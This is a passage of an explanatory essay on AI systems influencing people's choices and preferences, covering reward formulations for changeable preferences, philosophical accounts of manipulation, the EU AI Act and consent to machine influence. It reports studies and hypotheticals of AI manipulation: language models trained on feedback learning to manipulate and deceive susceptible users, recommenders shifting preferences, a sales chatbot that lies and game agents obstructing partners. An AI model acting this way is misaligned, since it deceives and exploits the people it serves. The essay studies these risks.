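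The robot could also ask what she is cooking. Ghose and colleagues give good reasons why that may not work: she might be talking to someone else, have a disability that makes speech difficult, or find the task too complicated to explain. In their own demonstrations, however, the human had to describe each action aloud so the robot could follow. Naming the recipe would have taken a few more words, and the researchers didn't compare their method with a robot that asks.

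They also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider gains nothing from revealing its goal. The hider follows one of several routes to a hiding place and dodges if it spots the seeker. The seeker robot shows itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. When the hider resumes its route, the seeker works out where it is going and cuts it off. In trials with real robots, again with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker caught it in about 27 timesteps. A seeker that explored at random took 39 timesteps longer, and one that simply chased the hider took 24 longer.

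Revealing the person's goal helps the cook in the kitchen, but in the game it helps the seeker. The robot uses the same principle to find critical decision points in both settings, and how it uses what it learns depends on the rest of its objective. A cook who knew that the robot was trying to guess her recipe could reach for the kale sooner, whereas a hider who knew what the seeker was doing would change her route.

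### When the partner's preferences change

In all these cases, the partner wants the same thing throughout. A player who stops fetching onions because the agent keeps blocking access to them has changed her plan, but she may still like onions as much as before. Some agents could also change what people want, and then there is no fixed aim against which to compare the agent's reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines this problem.

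The paper extends the standard description of states, actions and rewards to what it calls a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The extra ingredient is θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events:

next s, next θ ~ T( · | s, θ, a )

reward = R_θ(s, a, next s)

The agent's actions can now change the person's preferences as well as the kitchen, and the same event can be worth more or less to her depending on what her preferences have become. The agent influences her preferences if they develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. The paper calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every set of preferences θ she could come to have.

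Suppose a partner values cooking at 10 a round and plating at 4. Left alone, she would cook every round and her tastes would stay the same. The agent steers her into plating instead, and after ten rounds she has come to value cooking at 4 and plating at 12. Over 50 rounds, the totals are:

| Values used to judge the rounds | Left alone | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Her original values | 500 | 200 |
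| Her later values | 200 | 600 |
| Her values at each moment | 500 | 520 |

The steering was a mistake by her original values but a great success by her later ones. The moment-by-moment total depends on how long the game lasts. Compared with always cooking, she loses 6 a round for ten rounds, a total of 60, and then gains 2 a round, so steering raises the total only if more than 30 rounds follow those ten.

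The numbers don't determine which row to use. If the push were from watching television to playing the piano, rather than from cooking to plating, many people would be grateful for it. With the same figures, a push from seeing friends to gambling would be sinister. The paper makes the same point about its own examples, where a different story can reverse our judgement of the influence without changing the mathematics.

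### Eight ways to define success

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives that designers might give an agent when preferences can change. The table applies each objective to the 50 rounds above.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Steers her to plating? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, by her values at that moment | Yes (520 against 500) | It pays to make people easier to please |
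| Final reward | Every moment, by her values at the end | Yes (600 against 500) | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every moment, by her values at the start | No | It can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Every moment, by the values she would have had without the agent | No | The agent can't help her values improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her values develop | No | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
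| Myopic reward | The present moment only | No | The agent is less capable and can still do harm |
| Privileged reward | Every moment, by one set of values that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to decide which values are right |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that every set of values rates at least as highly as doing nothing | No | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The paper's main example of what goes wrong with real-time reward is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100, so the system's total reward is positive from the third showing on. The paper also proves a general result for simple cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change. An agent that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the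 person's average reward afterwards is higher than the best average she could have had without it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user likes at the time.

A short planning horizon would protect Bob, but a system that considers only the next click will recommend clickbait, which users enjoy briefly and which makes them trust its recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead can account for this loss of trust, but it also has time to benefit from changing people, so the paper finds no horizon length that is safe in general.

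Going by the person's initial values is the cautious choice in the plating example, but it fails in the case of Derek, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An assistant that goes by his initial values should make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Going by the values he would have had without the assistant doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

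ParetoUD is the paper's own attempt to allow good influence without deciding whose values count. ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.) Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, judged by the values θ. The agent may use π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach

and, among the policies that pass, it must pick one that can't be improved for one set of values without making it worse for another. The plating example fails this test because her original values rate the steering at 200 and doing nothing at 500. Had she valued plating at 11 from the start and simply never tried it, both sets of values would have favoured the steering, and the agent could have gone ahead. ParetoUD therefore permits an agent to correct somebody's ignorance, but it rarely permits a change of taste that she would have objected to beforehand. That would also rule out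 a good deal of education and therapy, where people sometimes come to value things they used to dismiss.

The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its examples are small, and it reports no experiments. A single counterexample shows that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use. The analysis also assumes that the agent already knows the person's values and how they change, and that "doing nothing" is well defined. A real agent would have to estimate all of this, which makes the problem harder. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

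### Learning from users' approval

Language models can face a similar incentive when companies train them on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likens this to final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. A reply can earn their preference by being useful, but also by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison is loose, and the paper also lists this kind of training as an example of myopic reward.

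Williams and colleagues tested the risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. They found that the models can learn to target the users most susceptible to manipulation without being instructed to, unlike the chatbots with hidden goals in the earlier experiments. Since the users were simulated, the result doesn't show how often such targeting would develop with real people.

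Training can favour manipulating only susceptible users, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest reply pleases 70% of users, while a manipulative reply pleases 90% of the susceptible users, who make up 5% of the total, but only 40% of everybody else. A model that manipulates everyone gets 42.5% approval, far below the 70% for honesty, so training would discourage it. A model that recognises the susceptible users and manipulates only them gets 71%. A company that looked only at the approval rate would see a slight improvement, and the 95% of users who still received honest replies would notice nothing wrong.

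## What makes influence manipulation, and what does the law forbid?

A person can object to how somebody steered her even if she ends up better off, which has been the test for steering so far. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a martini lover who plans an evening of drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads them and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think her friends have manipulated her, even though she made the better decision, because she doesn't know that they set out to change her mind.

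An agent that leaves a plate beside its partner may be doing something similar, or it may just be acting as any considerate cook would. Which is true depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Most accounts distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion. Susser and colleagues explain the difference with a manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts will earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she acts openly and the team can still say no. Threatening to fire anyone who refuses is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option. Coerced people can still reason, and the threat works only because they understand it, whereas manipulation interferes with how people decide.

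Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts certain foods at eye level. Putting a plate within the partner's reach is very similar.

Some defenders of nudges argue that food has to be placed somewhere, so choosing the place deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the case of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other, and who deliberately knocks a rival candidate out of the door. The fact that some bumping is unavoidable doesn't excuse his push. Similarly, players in the Berkeley recordings sometimes left plates on counters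 by mistake, but that doesn't settle whether an agent may leave one there on purpose.

Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not hidden and do not exploit such weaknesses.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional influence on someone's decisions that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague. For example, a smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet doesn't know the psychology that makes it effective, and it's unclear whether that makes the influence hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that it isn't hidden if she is right about roughly what the picture is for. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it, hoping to turn smokers into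 drinkers, the influence would be hidden, because an assumption that people can normally rely on would be false.

A more serious objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues reply that if the target can't resist, the influence is coercion, and if she could resist and doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons but the decision is still hers. This is consistent, but it makes every successful guilt trip either coercion or a poor sort of persuasion, and few people would describe a guilt trip as either.

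Other philosophers keep the idea of secrecy but apply it to the manipulator's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Whitfield holds that a manipulator uses methods that make her intentions deniable. This view doesn't cover the teenager, whose aim is obvious, but it fits an agent whose obstruction could pass for clumsiness.

Researchers also disagree about why hidden influence is bad. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that somebody can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If that is right, showing that the Berkeley agent harmed its partners' autonomy would require evidence that they became less able to make their own decisions, not just that the agent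 hid its purpose.

### Faulty states of mind

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and provoking unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. On this account, deception is one kind of manipulation, which works through false beliefs.

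Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered". On this account, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the state of mind he is trying to produce in the target as faulty. A man who believes a false rumour and spreads it is mistaken, but he isn't manipulating anyone. Others prefer an objective standard of fault, and Anne Barnhill adds that the fault typically goes against the target's own interests.

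Pressure is the main difficulty for this account too. Nagging and peer pressure can influence people without giving them a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her.

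Noggle replies in a 2025 book that manipulative pressure also leads people into a mistake, because it gets them to act against their own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea makes this mistake. But a parent might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Noggle's explanation of pressure is convincing.

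The martini lover's friends pose the opposite problem. They showed her relevant articles, and nothing suggests that this made her beliefs or feelings less accurate. On Noggle's account, they therefore don't seem to have manipulated her, but Susser and colleagues think she would feel manipulated if she found out.

### Influence that ignores reasons

Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows that person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This account does not require a plan to deceive, which makes it attractive for analysing machines. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that generative AI systems can influence people even when no human intended it. He adds that influence with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, is still a problem if it bypasses people's reasoning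 or consent.

Klenk's account may cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses dressing up for an interview as a counterexample to the broader idea that all non-rational influence is manipulative. A suit is weak evidence of how someone will work from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing one manipulation. Klenk's description also seems to fit an applicant who wears a suit only because suits help people get hired, without caring whether it gives the interviewer a reason to hire her. Klenk could answer that the suit does give a reason, since it shows that she takes the job seriously. But she would still be indifferent to whether it did, and his account is about that indifference.

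This objection is stronger for trained agents. A score based on soup doesn't measure whether the partner sees a reason to act, so any agent trained only on that score is careless in Klenk's sense. So is a car that is rewarded for progress and edges into a gap in full view of the driver behind. This may be a fair criticism of how engineers design rewards, but it doesn't help us distinguish a helpful action, such as providing a plate, from a trick.

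### Judging the plate and the onions

The table applies each account to the two manoeuvres from the Berkeley study.

| Account | Leaving a plate | Blocking the onions |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion: only one acceptable option is left | No, she can ignore the plate | Only if nothing else is worth doing |
| Nudge: no option is forbidden | Yes | No, it takes an option away |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | Weakly, if she doesn't know about the bonus | Only if she misreads what the agent is doing |
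| Manipulation as deniable intentions | Possibly | Yes, if it passes for clumsiness |
| Manipulation as faulty states of mind | Probably not | Probably not |
| Manipulation as pressure | No | Yes |
| Manipulation as carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes |

The partner can see the plate, so the question for Susser and colleagues is whether she understands why it is there. A cook who finds a plate beside her will probably assume her partner wants the soup served quickly. If all soups score the same, she is right and nothing is hidden. In the Berkeley game, though, she didn't know about the delivery bonus, so her assumption was incomplete, rather like the smoker's assumption about the picture on the packet.

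However, the plate's influence doesn't depend on her ignorance. Alan Strudler, another philosopher whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, suggests that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. A partner who learned about the bonus would have more reason to take the plate. By contrast, the adversary that steered people towards one of two squares would have lost much of its power if they had known how it was placing the rewards. In their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that a manipulator exploit a weakness in how the target decides. Taking a nearby plate to serve a finished soup is hardly a weakness, so plate placement is at most a mild case of manipulation.

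The case is harder if delivering soup hurts the partner's wrist, as in the earlier example, because the plate then draws her attention to a job whose harm to her may outweigh its benefit. This could be manipulation by Barnhill's standard, which takes the partner's interests into account. It is not manipulation by Noggle's, because nothing in the agent's objective counts attention to the plate as a mistake. In Noggle's sense, an agent with no information about wrists can't manipulate anyone about them, however much harm it does.

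Onion blocking is harder to classify. Micah Carroll suggested that it could be seen as coercion because it is visible and removes an option. But a blocked partner can still fetch tomatoes or a plate, or wait. As far as she knows, a tomato soup is worth as much as an onion soup, so she has lost very little. If coercion means leaving a person only one acceptable option, this is ordinary obstruction. It would become coercion if the kitchen were so cramped, or the game so short, that fetching tomatoes was the only thing left worth doing.

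Coercion also usually works because the target understands what the coercer wants, but a player may not realise that the agent's behaviour has a purpose. If she has played with agents like those that kept bumping into people in Coordination Ring, she could easily mistake blocking for more bad navigation. If she then gives up on onions because her partner seems stuck, the influence is hidden from her even though she can see every move.

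A shared goal does not settle either verdict. The martini lover agreed with her friends about what was best for her, and Susser and colleagues still call what the friends did manipulation. But a shared goal does affect what people can safely assume. A teammate expects helpful moves, so her guess about the plate is more likely to be right when the agent actually shares her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trickery in games may not be wrong at all. That seems right for a feint against an opponent, who expects one, but players don't expect feints from their own side.

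Sharing a goal may even make secrecy harder to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend may be justified in manipulating her into staying away, but helping her honestly would still be better. In the Berkeley game, the honest way would have been to tell partners about the bonus. The agent couldn't do that, so this criticism applies to the people who design such agents.

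### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts mostly assume a manipulator with intentions and opinions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what could replace those assumptions when the manipulator is a machine whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They describe four features that a definition might include but don't claim to have found the right combination.

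**Incentives.** Researchers can check for an incentive to influence people, like the one described earlier for recommender systems, by drawing a causal influence diagram. Arrows connect the system's decisions to whatever they affect and finally to its reward. The incentive exists if a path from a decision to the reward runs through the person's behaviour. In the plate example, the agent's move changes the plate's position, which affects what the partner does, which affects the score. This path remains even if the designers remove the bonus, because a partner who serves the soup also frees the agent to do something else.

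A diagram like this shows which behavior would earn reward, but the agent may not have learned that behavior. The diagram can also miss manipulation learned from the training data, because an agent that imitates people may copy their tricks whether or not the tricks earn reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole training process instead of the objective alone. It can also be unclear how to draw the diagram, especially if the system doesn't divide the world into "beliefs" and "preferences" as people do.

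**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" in a thin sense. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this says nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact test based on criminal law. A system intends a result if

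- it could have acted otherwise,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- the result benefits it.

The Berkeley agent had six actions, and it benefited when its partner delivered a soup. It could see the partner's position and the nearest plate, so it could probably see at least some of what happened next. Foresight is the difficult condition. Leaving a plate has a higher Q-value (expected future score) if people tend to pick plates up, but a higher Q-value isn't a prediction that this partner will pick up this plate. The agent that blocked onions had also learned to predict its partner's next action, but its estimate of the benefit of blocking was still a score rather than a forecast that she would give up.

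Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues also discuss this test, which doesn't require looking inside the network. In the earlier arithmetic, leaving a plate was worth 29 points and not leaving one was worth 24. If the partner ignored plates, leaving one would be worth only 19. Researchers could retrain the agent on recordings of players who ignore plates. If the retrained agent stopped leaving them, the original agent had learned the manoeuvre because of its effect on people.

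That would show why training produced the manoeuvre, but not that the finished agent plans it each time. An agent's behaviour during a game is more direct evidence of planning. In Hong and colleagues' example game, the agent stopped blocking once it inferred that its partner had given up on onions. This looks purposeful, though it is only one game.

Leaving intent out of the definition would be simpler, but then a single accident could count as manipulation. For example, an agent that is still exploring at random might happen to stand in a doorway and change what its partner does.

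Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring covertness by how well people understand the system. Asking people whether they noticed the system influencing them is less reliable, because they tend to agree with what a question suggests and may be wrong about how the system works. In a cooking game, before anyone mentions influence, researchers could pause play and ask the partner what the agent will do next and which soups it prefers. A partner who answers well is probably not missing much about how the agent behaves.

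Carroll and colleagues also use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is persuaded if she meaningfully agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. In the onion-blocking case, the label therefore depends on the partner's state of mind. If she thinks the agent is stuck, she may have been manipulated. If she sees what it is doing and is happy to switch to tomatoes, she has been persuaded. If she sees it and is annoyed, she has been coerced, even though she has plenty of other things to do. This last result seems to stretch the idea of coercion too far, since the usual definition depends on what options she has left.

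**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Whether the plate does harm therefore depends on what would have happened instead. Leaving the sore wrist aside, the plate does no harm compared with doing nothing, because it raises the expected score. But if the agent had told the partner about the bonus and she had then delivered every soup, the pair would have scored 40 instead of 29. Compared with that, the plate leaves them 11 points worse off. We can't use a measure of harm to decide which comparison is fair.

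Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe. A student may also have asked for that influence.

### The EU's prohibition

Lawmakers face the same difficulties and must also write a rule that courts can apply. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, analyse the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 after further negotiation, so a court today would apply the final wording, not this draft.

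Under paragraph 1(a) of the draft, nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or its effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
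- This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The draft exempts subliminal techniques in approved therapies if the patient gives specific informed consent.

Paragraph 1(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, or known or predicted personality traits. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Unlike 1(a), it doesn't mention deceptive techniques or informed decisions, so it could apply to a system that exploits people openly.

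Because the text covers techniques with the "objective or effect" of distorting behaviour, a company couldn't defend itself just by showing that it never meant to distort it. The word "purposefully" is less clear. If the purpose has to be the company's, a trick that an agent discovered in training might not be covered. Franklin and colleagues suggest identifying manipulative techniques much as Carroll and colleagues do, by asking whether the system earns reward from the outcome, aims for it and acts covertly. On that reading, a trained policy could itself have the purpose.

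Franklin and colleagues also recommend a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering cases where a person is likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effect on her decisions and values. This could include a good deal of ordinary design, perhaps even placing a plate to influence a partner, so keeping harmless influence legal would depend mostly on the requirement of significant harm.

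Their definition of an informed decision has a different problem. It requires that the person understand the matter, have accurate information, understand the AI's influence, and not be manipulated. If manipulation makes a decision uninformed by definition, proving that a manipulative technique was used also largely proves the distortion, so the two elements are no longer separate tests.

They also argue that the law should protect preferences as well as behaviour. A system might change someone's preferences now but affect her behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to link the harm to the system. The earlier example of a cook who gradually comes to prefer plating is a harmless version of this.

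### A game agent, a warehouse robot and a sales assistant

Two hypothetical machines show behavior that the draft would cover but a cooking game wouldn't reveal. A warehouse robot earns reward for every box that leaves the building. It learns to park in front of the light boxes until workers pick up the heavy ones, and after some months several workers have injured their backs. A sales chatbot earns reward for selling loans and learns to tell customers that it has children and once took out the same loan.

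| Element of the draft | Game agent | Warehouse robot | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable for the plate, doubtful for blocking | Doubtful, since workers can see it | Yes, it lies |
| Distorts behaviour by impairing an informed decision | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the customer relied on the lie |
| Significant harm | No | Yes | Yes, if she can't afford the loan |
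| Exploits a vulnerability, under 1(b) | No | Only if it targets vulnerable workers | If it targets people in debt, for example |

The game agent is the easiest to clear, because its partners lose at most a few points. They lacked information that mattered to their decisions, but the researchers, not the agent, had withheld it.

The robot does serious harm but might still be legal under 1(a), because it doesn't deceive the workers or impair their judgement. They know it is in the way. A rule about informed decisions fits hidden influence much better than obstruction, which leaves people informed but takes away their options. Paragraph 1(b) could fill part of this gap. If the robot learned that workers on temporary contracts complain less and blocked them more often, a court might find that it was exploiting their economic situation. If it blocked everyone equally, the injuries would probably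 be a matter for workplace safety law instead.

The sales assistant comes closest to a clear violation, but somebody would still have to prove that it caused a customer's decision. The earlier experiment with hidden-goal chatbots shows why this is difficult. In financial decisions, about 60 in 100 people shifted towards harmful options with such a chatbot, compared with 36 in 100 with a neutral one. The hidden goal therefore accounts for about 24 of the 60, assuming that it pushed nobody the other way. This is strong evidence that the chatbot influences people in general, but there is only about a 40% chance that a particular customer who shifted would have decided differently with a neutral chatbot.

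### Deceptive practices in US consumer law

US consumer law addresses the problem through bans on deceptive trade practices. According to an analysis by Willis that Carroll and colleagues summarise, most such state and federal laws do not require proof that a company intended to deceive. This makes them similar to the "objective or effect" wording in the EU draft. But courts still treat intent as key evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm.

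Courts also commonly ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement. This test works poorly when a system chooses a message for one customer at one moment, because no typical customer sees it. The company may have generated so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover the one she saw.

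## What would valid consent to machine influence require?

Unlike a student who signs up for a tutoring system, the players in the Berkeley kitchen had not asked to be influenced, and they had no way to accept or refuse it. Micah Carroll told Science News that researchers across the field have yet to give people a way to tell a system which types of influence they accept. He imagined someone who doesn't mind an AI arguing for a strategy but doesn't want it to force her. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* says this matters outside games too, because an AI might block people's access to places or information, supposedly for their own good.

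Carroll's example covers argument and force, the two ends of the range, but nothing in between. The kitchen agent can't talk, so it can't argue, and leaving a plate beside someone doesn't force her to do anything. If a player gave exactly the permission Carroll describes, it would still be unclear whether the agent may leave the plate.

### Four conditions for an agent that finds its own methods

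Medical and research ethicists usually consider consent valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees voluntarily and can withdraw. The Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 guide to research on people, names the first three as the elements of consent and also expects researchers to let people withdraw.

The first condition is hard to meet when an agent learns its behavior. Nobody could have described plate placement to the players before training, because training produced it. But even before training, the designers know what earns reward, which actions the agent can take and what it can observe. After training, they can watch the agent play with test partners and describe what it does. Patients similarly consent to operations without a list of every cut, but they benefit from records of how the operation went for many earlier patients, whereas the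 Berkeley agents had only ten testers.

In that kitchen, the most relevant fact is the bonus, and a player who knows about it needs much less steering.

Telling players about an agent's influence doesn't ensure that they understand it. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments that told people about an attempt to influence them. In several, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what they had been told. A designer could show players a replay of the agent blocking a corridor and ask what the agent was doing before asking whether they accept this behavior.

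Agreement is voluntary only if refusing is a real option. The player would need another available partner, such as an agent that only adapts, and be able to switch without losing much pay or many points. A warehouse worker whose employer has bought the robot may have no such alternative. The agent also shouldn't ask for consent itself, because if agreement leads to more reward, training can favour whatever way of asking gets a yes.

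The right to withdraw is of little use to a player who hasn't noticed the agent's influence. Even a player who has noticed can't undo all of its effects by withdrawing. She can tell the agent to stop blocking her, but she may keep the habit of fetching tomatoes, and the agent may keep its estimate of her strategy unless somebody deletes it.

### What exactly would the partner agree to?

The agent could ask before each act, for example, "May I leave this plate here so that you serve the soup?" This gives the player the most control, but the question also reveals the agent's aim, so by saying yes she grants a request. Asking also takes time. In the earlier example, placing the plate gained the pair 5 points on average, so asking would not be worthwhile if the interruption lost them more than that.

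Some kinds of influence stop working once a machine asks for consent to them. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, discuss bots that pass as human. A bot can't sensibly ask its partner for permission to do this, because asking reveals that it is a bot, and she can't forget that even if she agrees. They conclude that people would have to agree in advance on a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. But an individual who rejects the policy would have no way to opt out, since nobody would tell her when it applies.

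Carroll's own example is consent to kinds of influence. Before the first game, the player might tick a box that lets the agent move objects to suit its plans and leave blank the one that lets it stand in her way. But a learning agent can find manoeuvres that fit neither description. If it stands in a narrow corridor, it may be blocking her or just waiting for a pot. It could also put a plate on every free counter, each of which she has permitted, until she has nowhere to put her onion down. The rule for unlisted manoeuvres therefore matters as much as the list. If everything unlisted is allowed, she has agreed in advance to any other manoeuvre the agent finds.

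A player could instead consent to a goal, whatever the means, which avoids the need for the list. She would be asked, "May the agent do whatever gets the team the most points?" She might happily say yes for a game of 400 timesteps, where the worst outcome is a dull few minutes. The same answer would be reckless in the warehouse, where the robot's goal of moving boxes out of the building sounds harmless but the means can injure the worker's back. People may also misunderstand the goal. A player who thinks the team earns points only for soups hasn't agreed to chase a bonus she has never heard of.

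Finally, she could accept the agent in a role. People who hire a coach don't approve each exercise, and they expect some pressure, but both sides know from custom roughly where it stops. Accepting a role can therefore cover methods that nobody foresaw. The drone-racing coach let better pilots make mistakes, as a learner might expect a human coach to do. Hong and colleagues also describe their agent as a kind of coach, but it was rewarded for the team's score, not the player's skill, so a player who accepted it as a coach would have been misled about whose interests it served. There are also no settled customs for machines yet, and people will probably expect of them what they expect of humans.

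For an agent like the one in the kitchen, consent to kinds of influence looks the most workable, as long as anything unlisted counts as refused and the designers ask again when tests reveal a new manoeuvre. This requires more of the designers than consent to a goal does, but it interrupts the game far less than asking before each act.

### Does disclosure destroy the effect?

All of this would be pointless if influence stopped working once people knew about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that default options, which take effect unless a person chooses something else, typically "work best in the dark".

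In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether defaults still influence people who are told about them. They used advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. They randomly assigned people to a hypothetical directive with answers already ticked, either to prolong life or to put comfort first. Among people who weren't told about the defaults, 46.9% of those with the comfort default chose comfort, averaged over five treatments, compared with 30.2% of those with the other default, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who read about the defaults beforehand, the gap was 10 points (50.7% against 41.2%). When the first group learned about the defaults afterwards and filled in a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained. The respondents were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, more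 educated than most Americans, and the article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, used real money. Students received €10 and could give part of it to a climate fund, which bought carbon emission licences and retired them. Some of them saw a default gift of €8, with or without an explanation. Bruns and colleagues gave these averages for 214 students in a 2016 working paper:

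| What the students saw | Average gift | Increase over no default |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | |
| Default only | €3.24 | €1.57 |
| Default, and a note that it might influence them | €2.49 | €0.82 |
| Default, and a note that it was meant to encourage higher gifts | €2.92 | €1.25 |
| Default, and both notes | €2.85 | €1.18 |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly (p = 0.773), and the researchers conclude that nudges can be transparent and still effective. But this is weak evidence that disclosure makes no difference. The note about influence reduced the effect of the default by €0.75, or roughly half. With just over 40 students per group, that estimate has a margin of error of about €1.30 either way, so the note could have removed none of the effect or all of it.

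In most other studies, defaults also still work when people are told about them. Bruns, describing a 2021 review he wrote with Yavor Paunov, says that transparent nudges are as effective as opaque ones. In a few experiments, including work reported in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, disclosure strengthened the default. Michaelsen found an exception in a study of donations, where the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed.

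But Michaelsen also doubts that these experiments compare disclosed nudges with hidden ones. Many people don't take in the disclosure, and many others notice the nudge without it. In one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. The disclosure can also influence people itself. When researchers tested one such message separately, its effect was nominally larger than the default's.

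*To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) proposes disclosure as a test of legitimacy. Under this test, if people still follow a nudge when they know how it works, they don't object to the choice, and if the nudge stops working, using it in secret was illegitimate. The second claim is persuasive, but the first is hard to reconcile with the advance directives, where opposite defaults each kept some of their effect after disclosure. Roughly one answer in ten would have been different on the form with the opposite default. Those people can't have endorsed both outcomes, so following a disclosed nudge is poor evidence of consent.

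### Bots that admit what they are

Disclosure had a much clearer downside in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with another person or with a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long defection. The researchers told some players the truth about which kind of partner they had, and gave 340 false information.

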